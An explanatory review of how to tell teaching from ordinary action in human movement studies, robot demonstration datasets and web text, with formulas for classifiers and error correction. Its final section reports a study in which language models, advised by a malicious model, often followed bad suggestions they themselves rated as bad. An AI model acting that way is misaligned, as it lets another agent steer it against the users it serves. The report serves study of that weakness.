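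Another 20 people judged the same clips with the faces blurred. Their accuracy was 52.47%, or about 42 clips out of 80, when guessing would get 40. This was still better than chance. Observers were more likely to think a mimed action was meant for them if the hand went higher. With real objects, none of the measured movements significantly predicted their answers. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that performers may have helped in ways the team didn't measure, such as turning the object toward the camera. This cue would be worth adding to a detector wherever the recordings show the object clearly.

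Even these modest accuracies are probably too high for ordinary footage, because the team favored typical clips when choosing the 80. Some performers in each group had behaved like the other group, so the team ranked the clips by how well their gaze and movement represented their context and chose from the top of the list. The team also required one real and one mimed action from every performer, which brought in some less typical clips, but a random sample would include more teachers who never look up.

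However, the team created the contexts with a single remark about a stranger in another room. People deliberately teaching someone they can see might behave more distinctively. Trujillo and colleagues note that mothers showing objects to infants use a larger range of motion and mark the beginnings and ends of their movements more sharply.

### Why amplified movements are easier to read

A second line of research seems at first to contradict these results. For the doctoral thesis *Investigating the Production and Perception of Movement Cues in Joint Action*, McEllin recorded people playing four-note melodies on a virtual xylophone. In the first experiment, 12 people learned melodies, played them while a student faced the wall, and then demonstrated them to the student. They raised the mallet substantially higher when demonstrating. Their speed did not change reliably, though McEllin cautions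 that 12 people may have been too few to detect a change.

This design compares each player with themselves, so people who naturally make large movements don't skew the result. But it doesn't separate the effect of teaching from the effect of having an audience, since the student could see only the demonstrations. In two further experiments, players also raised the mallet higher when they had to keep in time with a partner, even if the partner already knew the melody. Height therefore seems to be a sign that players are making their movements easy to follow, and teaching is only one reason to do that.

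In *Identifying others' informative intentions from movement kinematics*, McEllin, Sebanz and Knoblich (2018) then asked whether observers use such cues. They showed people animations in which a green dot, representing the head of a mallet, moved over a row of blue bars representing the keys. They raised the height of the strokes by 25%, lowered it by 25% or left it unchanged, and varied the duration in the same way. In one experiment, 20 people watched 180 of these animations and judged whether each showed someone playing alone or teaching. They answered "teaching" more often as the strokes got higher, and less often when the strokes were fast and low.

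When the team varied the duration much more, up to twice the original, slow playing strongly increased the number of "teaching" answers. But observers were less likely to see teaching in slow strokes if the mallet took unusually long to come down. The team suggests the player may have looked hesitant.

So observers in this study used movement readily, while the observers of household actions barely benefited from it. Several differences in design help to explain this:

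- The animations contained only a moving dot. There was no face to look at and no bread or water to think about, so movement was all that observers could use.
- Observers saw the same melodies again and again with different heights, which let them compare one version with another. Someone watching a stranger peel a banana once has no way of knowing how high that person usually lifts their hands.
- The team set the size of the differences. Raising every stroke by a quarter makes a much cleaner contrast than natural behavior does when 40 people each have their own habits.

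The experiment's animations all used the average movements of people playing alone, so nobody in them was teaching and there was no right answer. The results show what people think teaching looks like, but not how often they are right. They may sometimes be wrong, because observers took slowness as a strong sign of teaching, while the real demonstrators in McEllin's thesis did not reliably slow down. If a company pays annotators to mark which recordings "look like teaching", they could mark people who were only working slowly.

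Larger or higher movement is the most common sign of teaching across the experiments. It appeared with both the household objects and the xylophone, but it is not universal. Liu and colleagues detected no difference in the area people's hands covered between moving a stick and describing that movement to someone else. Participants had to describe the path accurately enough for another person to reproduce it, so exaggerating its size would have been misleading.

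The other signs are less settled. Submovements increased in both the real and the mimed household actions, but McEllin's xylophone experiments don't test this because they measured only height and speed. Higher peak velocity seems to depend on the task, since the increase was clear when people mimed actions but not when they handled objects. Someone carrying a full glass, for example, can't exaggerate the movement without spilling. Holds did not differ reliably in either condition, although a pause is among the first things many people would expect from a teacher.

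### Repetition and unexpected paths

Repetition can be a much stronger cue than a slightly raised hand. Royka and colleagues showed people clips of a woman making everyday hand movements, such as wiping her hands. Her eyes were never visible. In some clips she made the movement once in the ordinary way. In others she repeated it three times, or made it in a position where it couldn't achieve anything. When asked which of two clips was communicative, American participants chose the repeated movement over the ordinary one 91% of the time and the displaced movement over the ordinary one 84% of the time. Given the same clips, participants from the Tsimane', a farming and foraging people in the Bolivian Amazon, did so 63% and 56% of the time. The difference between the groups may partly reflect how familiar each was with such tests.

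Sharp starts and stops made no detectable difference to how communicative the movements seemed. Submovements and holds measure much the same quality, so this is a reason to be cautious about them.

Royka and colleagues also showed people a walker's path from above, as a moving dot. Winding paths looked communicative in an open space but much less so when walls explained the turns, and the average rating fell from 4.64 to 2.99 on a seven-point scale. A detector that uses only joint data would give both walkers the same score because it has no information about the walls.

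*Expectation violations signal goals in novel human communication* (Buidze, Sommer and colleagues, 2025) reports a board game in which players communicated effectively by departing from the expected path. One player moved a token to their own goal while showing a partner, without words, which square was the partner's goal. Every step used up points. Many players stepped off the direct route into the partner's goal square and then stepped back, and partners found the right square 87% to 88% of the time. When players passed through the square on their way, partners found it 42% of the time in one group of participants and 29% in another.

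Royka and colleagues acknowledge that their studies treated practical and communicative goals as alternatives, although one action can serve both, as lessons usually do. Repetition will probably help most to identify teaching when the teacher undoes a step and does it again, such as by unfolding a finished paper boat to show the last fold. It will help least with tasks such as hammering and stirring, where people repeat the same movements even when they aren't teaching.

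A teacher may also stop exaggerating once the learner has understood. Pezzulo, Donnarumma and Dindo (2013), in *Human Sensorimotor Communication*, also model people as putting in extra effort to make their actions clearer. In an earlier experiment of theirs, the better-informed partner in a shared task stopped exaggerating as the other became less uncertain. A detector trained on people's first demonstrations could therefore mistake later demonstrations in a lesson for ordinary behavior.

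Their model also predicts where in a movement the exaggeration will be greatest. In a simulation of reaching to the left or right, the exaggerated path differed most from the ordinary one near the beginning, when the two reaches would otherwise look alike, and then returned to it. Averaging over the whole reach would therefore dilute the difference. The same exaggeration can serve purposes other than teaching, though. Pezzulo and colleagues mention soccer players, who use it to mislead opponents.

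### Gaze and speech in people teaching robots

Gaze into the camera was the strongest sign of teaching in the household experiment, so it is natural to look for gaze in recordings made for robots. In *Understanding Teacher Gaze Patterns for Robot Learning*, Saran, Thomaz and colleagues (2019) tracked the eyes of 20 people as they taught a robot to pour pasta and put down a ladle. The participants sometimes did the task themselves in front of the robot and sometimes took hold of its arm and moved it through the task.

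People giving demonstrations looked mostly at the objects they needed. When they did the task themselves, the object they looked at was the target of the current step at least 70% of the time for people new to robots and at least 75% for experienced users. Gaze also helped the robot learn what the person wanted. When Saran and colleagues added gaze to an inverse reinforcement learning method, the robot's performance loss fell by 67% for demonstrations people did by hand and by 54% for those in which they moved the robot's arm.

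Looking at an object before reaching for it is evidence about the goal of the task, not about whether the demonstrator intends to teach. People who make tea for themselves also look at the kettle before they reach for it. The study had no comparison group that did the task without teaching, so it can't show whether teachers look at objects differently. A detector should count looks at the audience separately from looks at the work, but a log of a teleoperated robot's joints contains neither.

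Speech has a similar gap in its evidence. Saran, Desai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Acoustic Patterns of Human Teachers Demonstrating Manipulation Tasks to Robots*, analyzed 18 people who taught a robot to open a box and cut a wooden banana. They asked half the participants to narrate what they were doing and told the others only that the robot could watch and listen. The share of each demonstration that people spent talking varied widely:

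| Way of teaching | Asked to narrate | Told the robot could listen |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task themselves | 90% | 58% |
| Moving the robot's arm | 72% | 28% |

All these people were teaching, so silence is poor evidence that someone isn't, particularly if both their hands are busy with a heavy robot arm. Constant talk may only mean that the person was asked to talk. To calculate a likelihood ratio for speech, researchers would also need to know how much people talk when they do the same tasks with no one to teach, which Saran and colleagues didn't record.

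What people say would probably be more useful than how much they talk, since people rarely give instructions like "now press here" when they are alone. But an automatic transcriber had a word error rate of 37% when people did the task themselves and 59% when they moved the robot's arm. The team used human transcribers instead.

### Building and testing a detector

The experiments suggest a procedure for anyone who can still make new recordings of the people in their data:

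1. Record each performer using the same object when there is nobody to teach, several times if possible. Keep the camera and any onlookers, so that the only difference is whether someone is there to learn.
2. Compute the signs for every recording, and express each one as a departure from that performer's own baseline on that object.
3. Fit a classifier to recordings of people whose instructions are known.
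4. Test it on performers who contributed nothing to the fitting.

For a measurement $x_k$, such as height, let $\mu_k$ be the performer's baseline average with that object and $\sigma_k$ the typical variation between repeats. A simple classifier, logistic regression, then adds up the evidence:

$$z_k = \frac{x_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}, \qquad \log\frac{P(\text{teaching})}{P(\text{acting})} = \beta_0 + \sum_k \beta_k z_k$$

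The fitted weights $\beta_k$ can be negative, so the classifier can account for tasks in which teachers move more slowly. The constant $\beta_0$ partly reflects how common teaching was in the training recordings, so it needs adjusting for a dataset in which teaching is rarer.

A baseline recording of each person helps if the measurement varies more between people than within one person. Suppose teaching raises the measurement by 0.2 standard deviations, and stable differences between people account for three quarters of the variance. Without a baseline, the best cutoff labels 54% of clips correctly. Subtracting each person's exact average would raise that to 58%, but subtracting a single baseline recording raises it only to about 56%, because that recording also varies randomly. If stable differences made up less than half of the variance, subtracting a single recording would make the classifier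 less accurate.

Averaging over many objects helps much more. With 31 recordings of a person in the unknown context and 31 matching baselines, the same assumptions give 78%. This figure is optimistic because it assumes that teaching affects everyone equally. It also requires the person to have had the same intent throughout.

Testing on performers who were not in the training data is essential. In the study by Trujillo and colleagues, each performer belonged to only one context and appeared in up to 62 clips. If a researcher split those clips at random into a training set and a test set, nearly every performer would appear in both. A classifier could then learn to recognize individual performers, for example by their height or arm length, and label their test clips correctly without detecting any sign of teaching. Keeping all of a performer's clips in the same set prevents this. Reserving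 some objects for the test set as well would show whether the detector works on new tasks.

Neither Trujillo and colleagues nor McEllin fitted a detector of this kind, so their results don't show how accurate one is likely to be. The human observers' performance gives a rough idea of what to expect from a single clip without a baseline.

### What one verdict is worth

Suppose an observer with the accuracies from the household experiment watches one clip and decides that the person was teaching. The observer gives this verdict for 57% of clips from people with a learner. Since they correctly recognize 67% of the other clips, they also give it for 33% of those. The likelihood ratio is 0.57/0.33, or about 1.7, much the same as for one clear path in the first grid experiment. If teaching and acting were equally likely beforehand, the probability of teaching is now

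$$\frac{0.57}{0.57+0.33} \approx 0.63$$

The opposite verdict lowers it to 0.43/(0.43 + 0.67), or 39%. If only one person in ten were teaching, a "teaching" verdict would raise the probability from 10% to 16%, so most clips with that label would still show ordinary behavior. With the faces hidden, a "teaching" verdict would raise a 50% probability to only 52%.

Watching more clips of the same person helps, but slowly. If the observer's errors were independent from clip to clip, the observer would need about 25 clips of a typical teacher to go from 50% to 95% confidence that the person is teaching, and more than 600 if the faces were hidden. Real errors are not independent, because someone who habitually looks into cameras will mislead the observer in every clip.

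## Labelling robot and first-person recordings by how they were made

Gaze was the strongest sign of teaching in the household experiment, and when faces were blurred, observers did barely better than chance. Most large robot datasets don't show the demonstrator's eyes. In teleoperation, the person stays out of the picture on purpose. *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) lists "teleoperator in camera view" among the mistakes that its collection rules aimed to prevent. Its recordings contain the robot's joint positions and speeds, the state of its gripper and three camera views of the work. A head-mounted camera doesn't show the wearer's face either, because it points away from it.

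How a recording was made is often better evidence of whether it shows teaching than an observer's verdict. If a clip comes from an ordinary factory shift, the chance of teaching might be 5%, and a "teaching" verdict from one of the household observers, with faces visible, would raise that to only 8%. It makes sense to check provenance first and use the classifier only when provenance leaves the question open.

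### What the controls do to a movement

In *How Should We Teach Robots?*, Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026) had eight people teach a robot arm to drop a peg into a bowl, touch a point with a probe and wrap a cable. Each person taught in three ways, by moving the arm by hand, using a joystick and making hand gestures. The probe task took about 20 seconds when people moved the arm by hand and about 40 with the joystick or gestures. The cable task took 24 seconds by hand and more than a minute with the other two. Everyone was teaching throughout, so these differences come from the controls.

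The controls also changed the path. Joystick movements came in separate pieces because people had to give separate commands for moving the gripper and turning it. Gesture paths wobbled when people tried to turn the gripper precisely. With the gesture system, people closed a hand to take control and opened it to let go of control while they moved the hand back to a comfortable position. The robot stood still while the hand was open, and in its log this looks just like a teacher's pause.

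Failures also depend on the controls. *FOMI* (2026), a paper on an interface that lets operators feel the forces on the gripper, reports how often three operators managed to pick up a fragile chip. They succeeded in 2 of 94 attempts with a virtual-reality controller, 65 of 97 with the force-feedback interface, and 198 of 226 with a version that needed no robot. If failures were used to measure skill, the same three people would be rated very poor or very good depending on the device they used.

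Controlling a robot with a joystick produces long, broken-up movements, so a detector that treats such movements as teaching will mislabel ordinary joystick recordings as teaching. Comparisons are only fair between people who used the same interface for the same task.

### Signs that can survive

The log still records the robot's path, so it shows when an operator swings wide to keep two goals distinct. But a beginner who misjudges the distance produces a similar path, and so does a worker whose company wants varied recordings, like the man in Shanxi who had to fold each garment differently.

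Pauses also survive, and they have even more causes. An operator may stop to mark the end of a step or to look for the right button. If the robot responds half a second late, a careful operator moves, waits to see the result and moves again. People paid a fixed sum per episode have a reason to hurry, even if they also want to teach, while people paid by the hour have a reason to dawdle. Reka (2026), an AI company that pays people per accepted hour to film their housework, checks submissions for signs that people stalled to earn more.

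The most promising sign of teaching may be a deliberate recovery, in which the operator makes a mistake on purpose to show how to fix it. An accidental slip looks much the same in one recording, but across many recordings, deliberate mistakes should happen at the same step and at normal speed, while slips should be scattered and become rarer with practice. Before anyone relies on this prediction, it needs to be tested on operators whose instructions are known.

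Practice can also make a series of demonstrations look like a lesson. Vanc and colleagues found that when people repeated a demonstration, the later attempt was usually more direct. A teacher who stops exaggerating once the learner understands would produce the same trend.

Published datasets may lack these signs even if the operators produced them. *MolmoAct2* (2026) describes a version of the DROID data whose 74,604 episodes are all successful and "free of significant pauses", because a filter had cut out the idle stretches. *RoboMIND* (2024) reports that quality inspectors removed failed trajectories from the main dataset, although the team released 5,000 of them separately. The *FOMI* team counted an attempt as a failure after more than two retries, so a patient demonstration of recovery could have been counted as a failure. A labeler should look for the unfiltered recordings first.

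### What the datasets document

Khazatsky and colleagues collected DROID with 50 people over 12 months. At each new scene, the collector entered every task that seemed possible there. The software then picked one at random and prompted the collector to record a demonstration. Afterwards the collector marked the result as a success or a failure. The release includes about 76,000 successes and 16,000 failures, with an ID for each collector. Crowd workers wrote the "language instructions" in the data later to describe the task, so they are not what the collector was told.

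The paper lists its data collectors among its authors. They knew that robots would learn from the recordings, and many of them must have understood how. This makes the case for labelling their recordings as teaching much stronger than it would be for recordings by a paid worker who has never seen the robot. But it doesn't show that any collector changed a movement for the robot's benefit.

*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) pooled 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, more than a million trajectories, and converted them to one format. No single label could fit the whole pool. Some of the older robot datasets that Khazatsky and colleagues compare contain recordings with no human demonstrator. Programs produced 70% of the trajectories in RoboSet, for example, and 15% of those in BridgeData V2. A scripted arm is neither teaching nor acting in the sense used here, so these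 recordings need a separate category. For the rest, the labeler has to go back to each original dataset. Measuring speed across the pool won't help, because O'Neill and colleagues trained their models with the same action value standing for a position on one robot and a velocity on another.

Newer collections can be just as hard to label. For *Any2Act*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 1.2 million teleoperated trajectories covering 10,000 tasks. They describe the source as "routine data collection" and explain how a vision-language model labeled and filtered it, but this doesn't establish what the operators intended. Their method takes any two recordings of the same task and treats one as a demonstration and the other as an attempt to follow it. A recording can therefore serve as a lesson for the model even if the operator didn't mean to teach.

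*ALOHA Unleashed* (2024) documents what its operators were told unusually well, because it includes the written protocols for its five tasks. Operators recorded 5 to 10 test episodes, which researchers reviewed. For a few tasks, including tying a lace, an operator also got a short tutorial on the best strategy. But if a researcher chose the strategy, the recorded path reflects the researcher's idea of a good lesson, which the operator may have been acting out.

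*HumanCOIN* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 12,500 hours of first-person recordings "built around human intent", but its intent data do not label anyone as teaching or acting. Intent here means the operator's state during the task, such as what the person is about to reach for and how hard they expect to grip. The evidence for it is gaze, electrical activity in the forearm muscles and, in 500 of the hours, brain activity.

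The instructions are more informative than the intent measurements. For 10,000 of the hours, Wu and colleagues asked people only to do the activity as they normally would. For the other 2,500, people followed a task sheet that showed how to arrange the objects and listed the steps in order. The first group mostly fits a label of acting. But the recorded activities include teaching, and about 340 of those hours come from classrooms, where the wearer may have been giving a lesson to the people in the room. Intent is unclear in the second group, because a person following a task sheet might be thinking of a future learner or only of the next step.

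In this dataset, a detector that treated longer recordings as teaching would pick out ordinary behavior instead. Recordings of people told to behave normally last 101 seconds on average, compared with 65 and 60 seconds in the two groups that used task sheets. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to their procedure, since they cut the ordinary episodes out of recordings that lasted hours.

Footage of people at work usually has clearer provenance. Build AI's *Egocentric-10K* contains 10,000 hours from head-mounted cameras in factories, and Voxel51's *egocentric 10k subset*, which covers one of those factories, describes the setting as "normal work operations". The footage has no sound, so it would be hard to spot an experienced worker saying "watch this" to a newcomer. Claru's *Egocentric-100K* reports a larger successor with 100,405 hours, and Labellerr's *10 Egocentric Datasets Reshaping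 Robotics and AI in 2026* (2026) reports an April release of about a million hours. Humaid's *EgoViz-120* contains 120 hours of trained operators mopping corridors, preparing food and doing laundry as their actual jobs.

Reka's 10,865-hour household dataset is slightly less clear-cut. Reka describes people recording their own routines without a task list, but its checks also reject video that doesn't match the "assigned activity", so the collectors evidently had some direction. They still had real chores to do, such as laundry, and neither the assignment nor the pay gave them a reason to do those chores more instructively.

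| Recordings | Relevant documentation | Label |
|---|---|---|
| DROID | Researchers recorded demonstrations to train robots | Teaching |
| Open X-Embodiment | 60 sources with different methods | Unknown until split by source |
| Any2Act training data | Routine teleoperation | Unknown |
| ALOHA Unleashed | Written protocols, reviews and some tutorials | Unknown |
| HumanCOIN, 10,000 hours | People asked to behave normally | Acting, except lessons |
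| HumanCOIN, 2,500 hours | Task sheets | Unknown |
| Reka household video | Own routines, paid per accepted hour | Acting |
| Egocentric-10K | Ordinary factory work | Acting |
| EgoViz-120 | Operators' actual jobs | Acting |

These labels apply to whole groups, and each group probably contains exceptions. The teaching label for DROID is the least secure of the firm labels because it relies on what the collectors knew rather than anything they did.

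### From metadata to an audited sample

The labeler first sorts the recordings by their metadata, setting aside anything a program produced and grouping the rest by instructions, pay, interface and task. The labeler then gives each group a starting probability of being teaching and writes down the reason. Recordings of a factory shift might get 5%, and recordings made from a task sheet 50%. These numbers are judgments, so they need checking later.

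The second step is to estimate intent for each operator within a group. One person's recordings share habits, so it helps to compare that person's paths, pauses and recoveries with those of other people who did the same task with the same controls. This requires operator IDs. Build AI's *Egocentric-100K* sorts its files by factory and worker, which makes the comparison possible. Reka's listed fields for its processed clips identify the source video and the country but not the collector.

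Even with IDs, there may not be enough evidence. *Egocentric-10K* averages 4.68 hours per worker, or about 90 clips, far short of the 600 or more that the household observers would have needed with faces hidden. DROID has about 1,500 successful episodes per collector, but if a collector always stops before closing the gripper, all of those episodes show the same habit. It is more informative to see whether the same person's behavior changes when the instructions or the pay rule change, as long as practice can't explain the difference.

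The third step is to audit a random sample from each group. The auditor has to learn the person's intent from something other than the movement, or the audit will only repeat the classifier's guesses. Contracts, instruction sheets and messages from supervisors are good sources. Interviews can help, preferably conducted soon after the recording and by someone other than the employer, since a worker may feel that "I was teaching the robot" is the right answer.

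### Correcting the share for errors

A classifier's count of teaching recordings needs correcting for its mistakes. Let $w$ be the true share of teaching and $f$ the share that the classifier flags as teaching. Its sensitivity $s$ is how often it flags a recording of teaching, and its specificity $c$ is how often it correctly leaves a recording of acting alone. The flags then include some of each kind:

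$$f = s\,w + (1-c)(1-w)$$

Solving for the true share gives

$$w = \frac{f + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

With the household observers' sensitivity of 57% and specificity of 67%, a flagged share of 45% implies a true share of 0.12/0.24, or 50%. Dividing by 0.24 multiplies any error in the flagged share by about four. With 275 independent clips, the flagged share is typically off by about 3 points, which puts the estimate of the true share off by about 12. Reducing the typical error in that estimate to 3 points would take about 4,800 clips.

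More clips can't correct a wrong sensitivity or specificity. If the specificity is really 62%, the same flagged share of 45% means that only 37% of the recordings are teaching. A flagged share below 33% or above 57% would reveal a problem, because the formula would then give a true share below zero or above 100%. Between those limits, the result looks plausible even if the sensitivity or specificity is wrong.

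The household figures also come from clips with visible faces. When the faces were blurred, observers were right about 52% of the time. If teaching and acting clips are equally common, that makes the correction's denominator about 0.05, which turns a 3-point error into one of about 60 points. A correction based on such an observer would be useless for teleoperated data.

The audit itself is a better source. If the auditor establishes the intent behind 200 randomly drawn recordings and half are teaching, that sample gives the share of teaching directly, with a typical error of 3.5 percentage points. Using the same 200 recordings only to measure the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, and then correcting its count for the whole dataset, gives a typical error of 14 points. Combining the two sources optimally helps only about as much as auditing a dozen more recordings. The correction is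 therefore mainly useful with a better classifier, or for a dataset that can't be audited but closely resembles one that has been.

### What to record at collection

Most of this work would be unnecessary if collectors wrote down a few facts at the time. The metadata that Khazatsky and colleagues, Wu and colleagues and Reka list have no field for the person's intended audience. Anyone planning a new collection should keep:

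- the exact instructions, including on-screen prompts, task sheets and tutorials, and the date of any change
- the person's own account of who or what would learn from the recording, taken after the session, because asking beforehand could put a learner in their mind
- the pay rule and the reasons for rejecting a recording, since people may adapt to both
- the interface, any delay in the controls, and how much practice the person had had
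- the unfiltered recording, with its pauses, retries and failures
- some paired episodes in which the same person does the same task with and without an audience that needs to learn it.

Paired episodes are the most valuable item because they show how each person's behavior changes when there is someone to teach. The person uses the same controls in both episodes, so the joystick's effects largely cancel out. In teleoperation, the collector can ask an operator to clear a table because it needs clearing, and promise that no model will train on the recording, but must then keep that promise. The collector should randomize the order of the episodes, because practice will make the second one look more efficient.

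DROID's collectors recorded up to 100 trajectories per scene in about 20 minutes of robot movement, so five pairs would add about two minutes.

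## Recognizing instruction in text and narrated video

A web page seldom comes with a task sheet, a pay rule or an operator ID, but its wording can reveal more about the intended audience than a gripper's path does. A writer who stops to define a term, for example, must expect readers who don't know it. Programs already sort billions of pages by type, and several have a class for how-to text. That label is only a proxy for demonstrator intent, because a page can look like a lesson even if its writer didn't mean to teach.

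### Three questions about a text

We can ask of any text whether someone wrote it to instruct, whether it has the form of instruction, and whether a learner would benefit from it. A good recipe gets three yeses. These documents get mixed answers:

- A programmer writes a twenty-line script, without comments, that renames holiday photos by date.
- A page called "How to fix a dripping tap in five steps" has five numbered steps, and four of them are reasons to buy the company's repair kit.
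- An appeal court settles a dispute about a fence and explains at length how lower courts should settle similar ones.

| Document | Written to instruct | Form of instruction | Useful to a learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | No | No | Yes, to a beginner in programming |
| Sales page | No | Yes | Hardly |
| Judgment | Partly | No | Yes, to a law student |

Only the first column is about teaching. The judges were partly teaching, because they chose some of their words based on what lower courts would learn from them. The seller chose words to sell kits, and would drop the numbered steps if they stopped helping sales.

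People who filter training text often use a single score for educational value, which is closest to the third column. Idahl, Droste and colleagues (2026) point out in *propella-1* that legal analysis may get a low score even though it is valuable for training, while a heavily commercial page may get a high one. Neither score shows what the writer was trying to do.

### Labels for registers and formats

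Linguists sort web text by register, and the best-known collection for this is the Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE), which contains nearly 50,000 texts from the open web. *Explaining Classes through Word Attribution* (2021) lists its eight main classes as narrative, opinion, how-to, interactive discussion, informational description, informational persuasion, lyrical and spoken. A later version adds machine translation. *Register Always Matters* (Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues, 2025) describes the how-to class as recipes and instructions.

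The people who labeled these texts often disagreed. *Babbar26 main × genre* (Bournonville, Levy and colleagues, 2026) cites an agreement of 0.66 for CORE's eight main classes and 0.53 for 56 finer ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GINCO, a Slovene collection with 24 classes, reached 0.71. Even careful labelers can disagree, because some documents don't clearly belong to any one register, or to any register at all, as *Beyond the English Web* (2021) notes.

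Researchers then trained a classifier on hand-labeled text and ran it over HPLT v2, a huge web collection described in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025). The classifier's F1 score, which balances missed labels against false ones, averaged 77% in the five languages it had trained on and 66% in eleven others. It gave the how-to label alone to 1.8% of the English data and more than one label to another 23.6%, so the share with any how-to label could be from 1.8% to 25.4%. Pages that mix how-to with something else are common. In a less filtered version of the English data, Myntti and colleagues had about 100 billion tokens of how-to text and 70 billion tokens classed as both how-to and informational description.

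In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) used a tool called WebOrganizer, which gives each web page one of 24 topics and, separately, one of 24 formats. The "Tutorial" format covers recipes, do-it-yourself instructions, WikiHow pages and Khan Academy courses. A page must contain the instructions themselves to fit this format. Other formats include personal blogs, product pages, news articles, academic writing and spam.

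Wettig and colleagues had a large language model, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, label pages by picking the format that best described each page's "style, purpose and origin", which combines the first two of our questions. They shuffled the options for every page, gave the model five tricky examples with explanations, and told it not to take shortcuts such as assuming that "/blog/" in an address means a blog. They then trained a much smaller classifier, first on a million labels from a cheaper Llama model and then on 80,000 from the large one.

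The small classifier agreed with the large model, Llama, on 91.8% of pages, and on 80.5% for the format it handled worst. These figures leave out the 21% of pages on which Llama was less than 75% confident, which probably include many of the hard cases. On the remaining pages, Llama gave the same answer 97% of the time when the options and examples were reordered. These results measure agreement with Llama, not how often Llama was right about a writer's purpose.

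Tutorials made up 3.6% of the 200 billion tokens that Wettig and colleagues labeled, but much teaching falls outside that class. A company's guide to its own product counts as "Customer Support", an expert's answer to a beginner as "Q&A Forum", and a lecture as "Audio Transcript", which also covers court hearings and films. Adding customer support, question-and-answer forums, FAQs and technical documentation to the tutorials brings the total to 6.2%, and adding encyclopedia-style articles brings it to 9.8%. A dataset's instructional share therefore depends heavily on which categories are counted as instruction.

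As with the robot recordings, a classifier's errors distort the count. If 3.6% of pages were tutorials, a classifier that found 90% of them but wrongly flagged 3% of other pages would flag 6.1% of all pages.

Idahl and colleagues separate more of these questions. Their propella-1 models label each document on 18 properties, including content type, educational value, audience level and commercial bias. A document can have several content types, so the dripping-tap page could be both "instructional" and "transactional", with a heavy commercial bias. However, content type still combines structure and purpose. The largest model's agreement with Gemini-3-Pro averaged 0.779 out of 1 across 17 properties. Idahl and colleagues did not compare the labels with human ones, so they warn that this agreement could hide errors that both models make. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) likewise has separate fields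 for page type, complexity and quality, for 23.6 billion documents.

Bournonville and colleagues, by contrast, asked people only about a page's layout. Their five classes are article, list, landing page, single item and interactive page. A grid of products is a list, even if the page is meant to sell them. Two sets of labels agreed on 84.5% of pages at first, and on 97.1% after the team added rules for ambiguous cases and labeled the pages again. But a tutorial and a news report would usually both be articles, so the labels are little help in finding teaching.

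| Scheme | Instructional class | Source of the labels | Agreement | Instructional share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE registers | How-to | People, then a classifier | 0.66 between people; classifier F1 of 77% | 1.8%, without mixed pages |
| WebOrganizer | Tutorial | Llama, then a classifier | 91.8% with Llama, on confident pages | 3.6% |
| propella-1 | Instructional, procedural | Several language models, then a smaller one | 0.779 with Gemini-3-Pro, all properties | Varies by collection |
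| Babbar26 | None | People | 97.1% between two sets of labels | Not applicable |

The shares come from different collections of web pages, so the gap between 1.8% and 3.6% says little about which scheme finds more instruction.

### Asking a language model about motives

To label purpose, language models need some ability to work out why a person said something. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the one that made HumanCOIN, tested this ability in three ways.

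The first test was a two-player game, with the same model playing both roles. Each player looked at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimated how many more there were of one color than the other. The second player had harder pictures with the same answers, and could revise each estimate after seeing a number from the first player. That number was either advice or the first player's real answer, which the second player had "spied." A rival has a reason to give bad advice but no reason to fake a private answer, so a spied number deserves more trust.

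Like people, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet moved further toward numbers they had spied than toward numbers given as advice. They also moved further when the two players shared the reward than when they competed for it. But the models became much easier to sway when they reasoned step by step before answering. In three of four cases they moved more than 60% of the way to the other player's number, compared with 34% for people given advice and 37% for people who spied.

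The prompt told the models which numbers were advice, so this test shows that they can use a person's intent once they know it, whereas a detector has to identify the intent first. In this game, a rival's deliberately chosen example is also worth less than an accidental one, the reverse of what happens with a helpful teacher.

The second test varied how helpful the speaker was. Wu and colleagues compared the models' judgments with a mathematical model of a speaker who cares about both sides. If the listener takes action $a$, the listener gains $R_L(a)$, the speaker gains $R_S(a)$, and the speaker values the result at

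$$R_{\text{joint}}(a) = g\,R_L(a) + (1-g)\,R_S(a)$$

where $g$ is the speaker's goodwill, from 0 for pure selfishness to 1 for pure kindness. Suppose the tap-repair kit earns the seller 10 points but leaves the buyer 4 points worse off. The seller values a sale at $10 - 14g$, and will recommend the kit if $g$ is below about 0.71. A listener who doubts the seller's goodwill should therefore learn almost nothing from the recommendation.

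Each model read recommendations about finance, property and medicine from four people with four possible incentives each. It rated how good the recommended option was, how much it trusted each person, and how much each incentive was worth to them. Wu and colleagues put the trust and incentive ratings into the formula and checked whether its predictions matched the model's ratings of the options. The correlation was 0.91 for GPT-4o and between 0.79 and 0.88 for three other large models. It was about 0.7 for two of OpenAI's reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.33, and its correlation was slightly negative when it was advising a user instead of deciding for itself.

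For the third test, Wu and colleagues took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos and removed the brand names. Three models rated the product, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the channel gained from the deal. This time no correlation with the formula was higher than 0.19, and several were close to zero. Adding an instruction to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised the highest correlation to 0.31. The models also did better on short segments than on long ones, which suggests that other details interfered with their ratings.

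Part of the drop may come from differences in the test material. The researchers varied trust and incentives widely in the second test, but every YouTube channel in the third had a sponsor. If a model rates 300 sponsored channels much alike, its ratings vary too little to correlate strongly with anything. The scores also measure whether a model's ratings are mutually consistent, so a model could recognize every advertisement and still score low. None of the three tests asked a model to distinguish lessons from other text.

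The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025, but newer ones have a related weakness. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 24 tasks such as picking a genuine bargain from a set of online listings. An adviser, also a language model, sent them helpful or malicious suggestions. When asked to put a value on following each suggestion, the models could generally tell good advice from bad, but they often followed the bad advice while doing the tasks. A program that asked for the value first and used it to decide whether to take the advice restored performance to roughly its level without an adviser.

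Both studies support asking explicitly about purpose. A labeler who asks a model only "Is this a good tutorial?" relies on the model to detect any sales pitch and lower the page's rating. It is safer to first ask who the writer was addressing, what the writer stood to gain, and which sentences support those answers, and then ask about quality.

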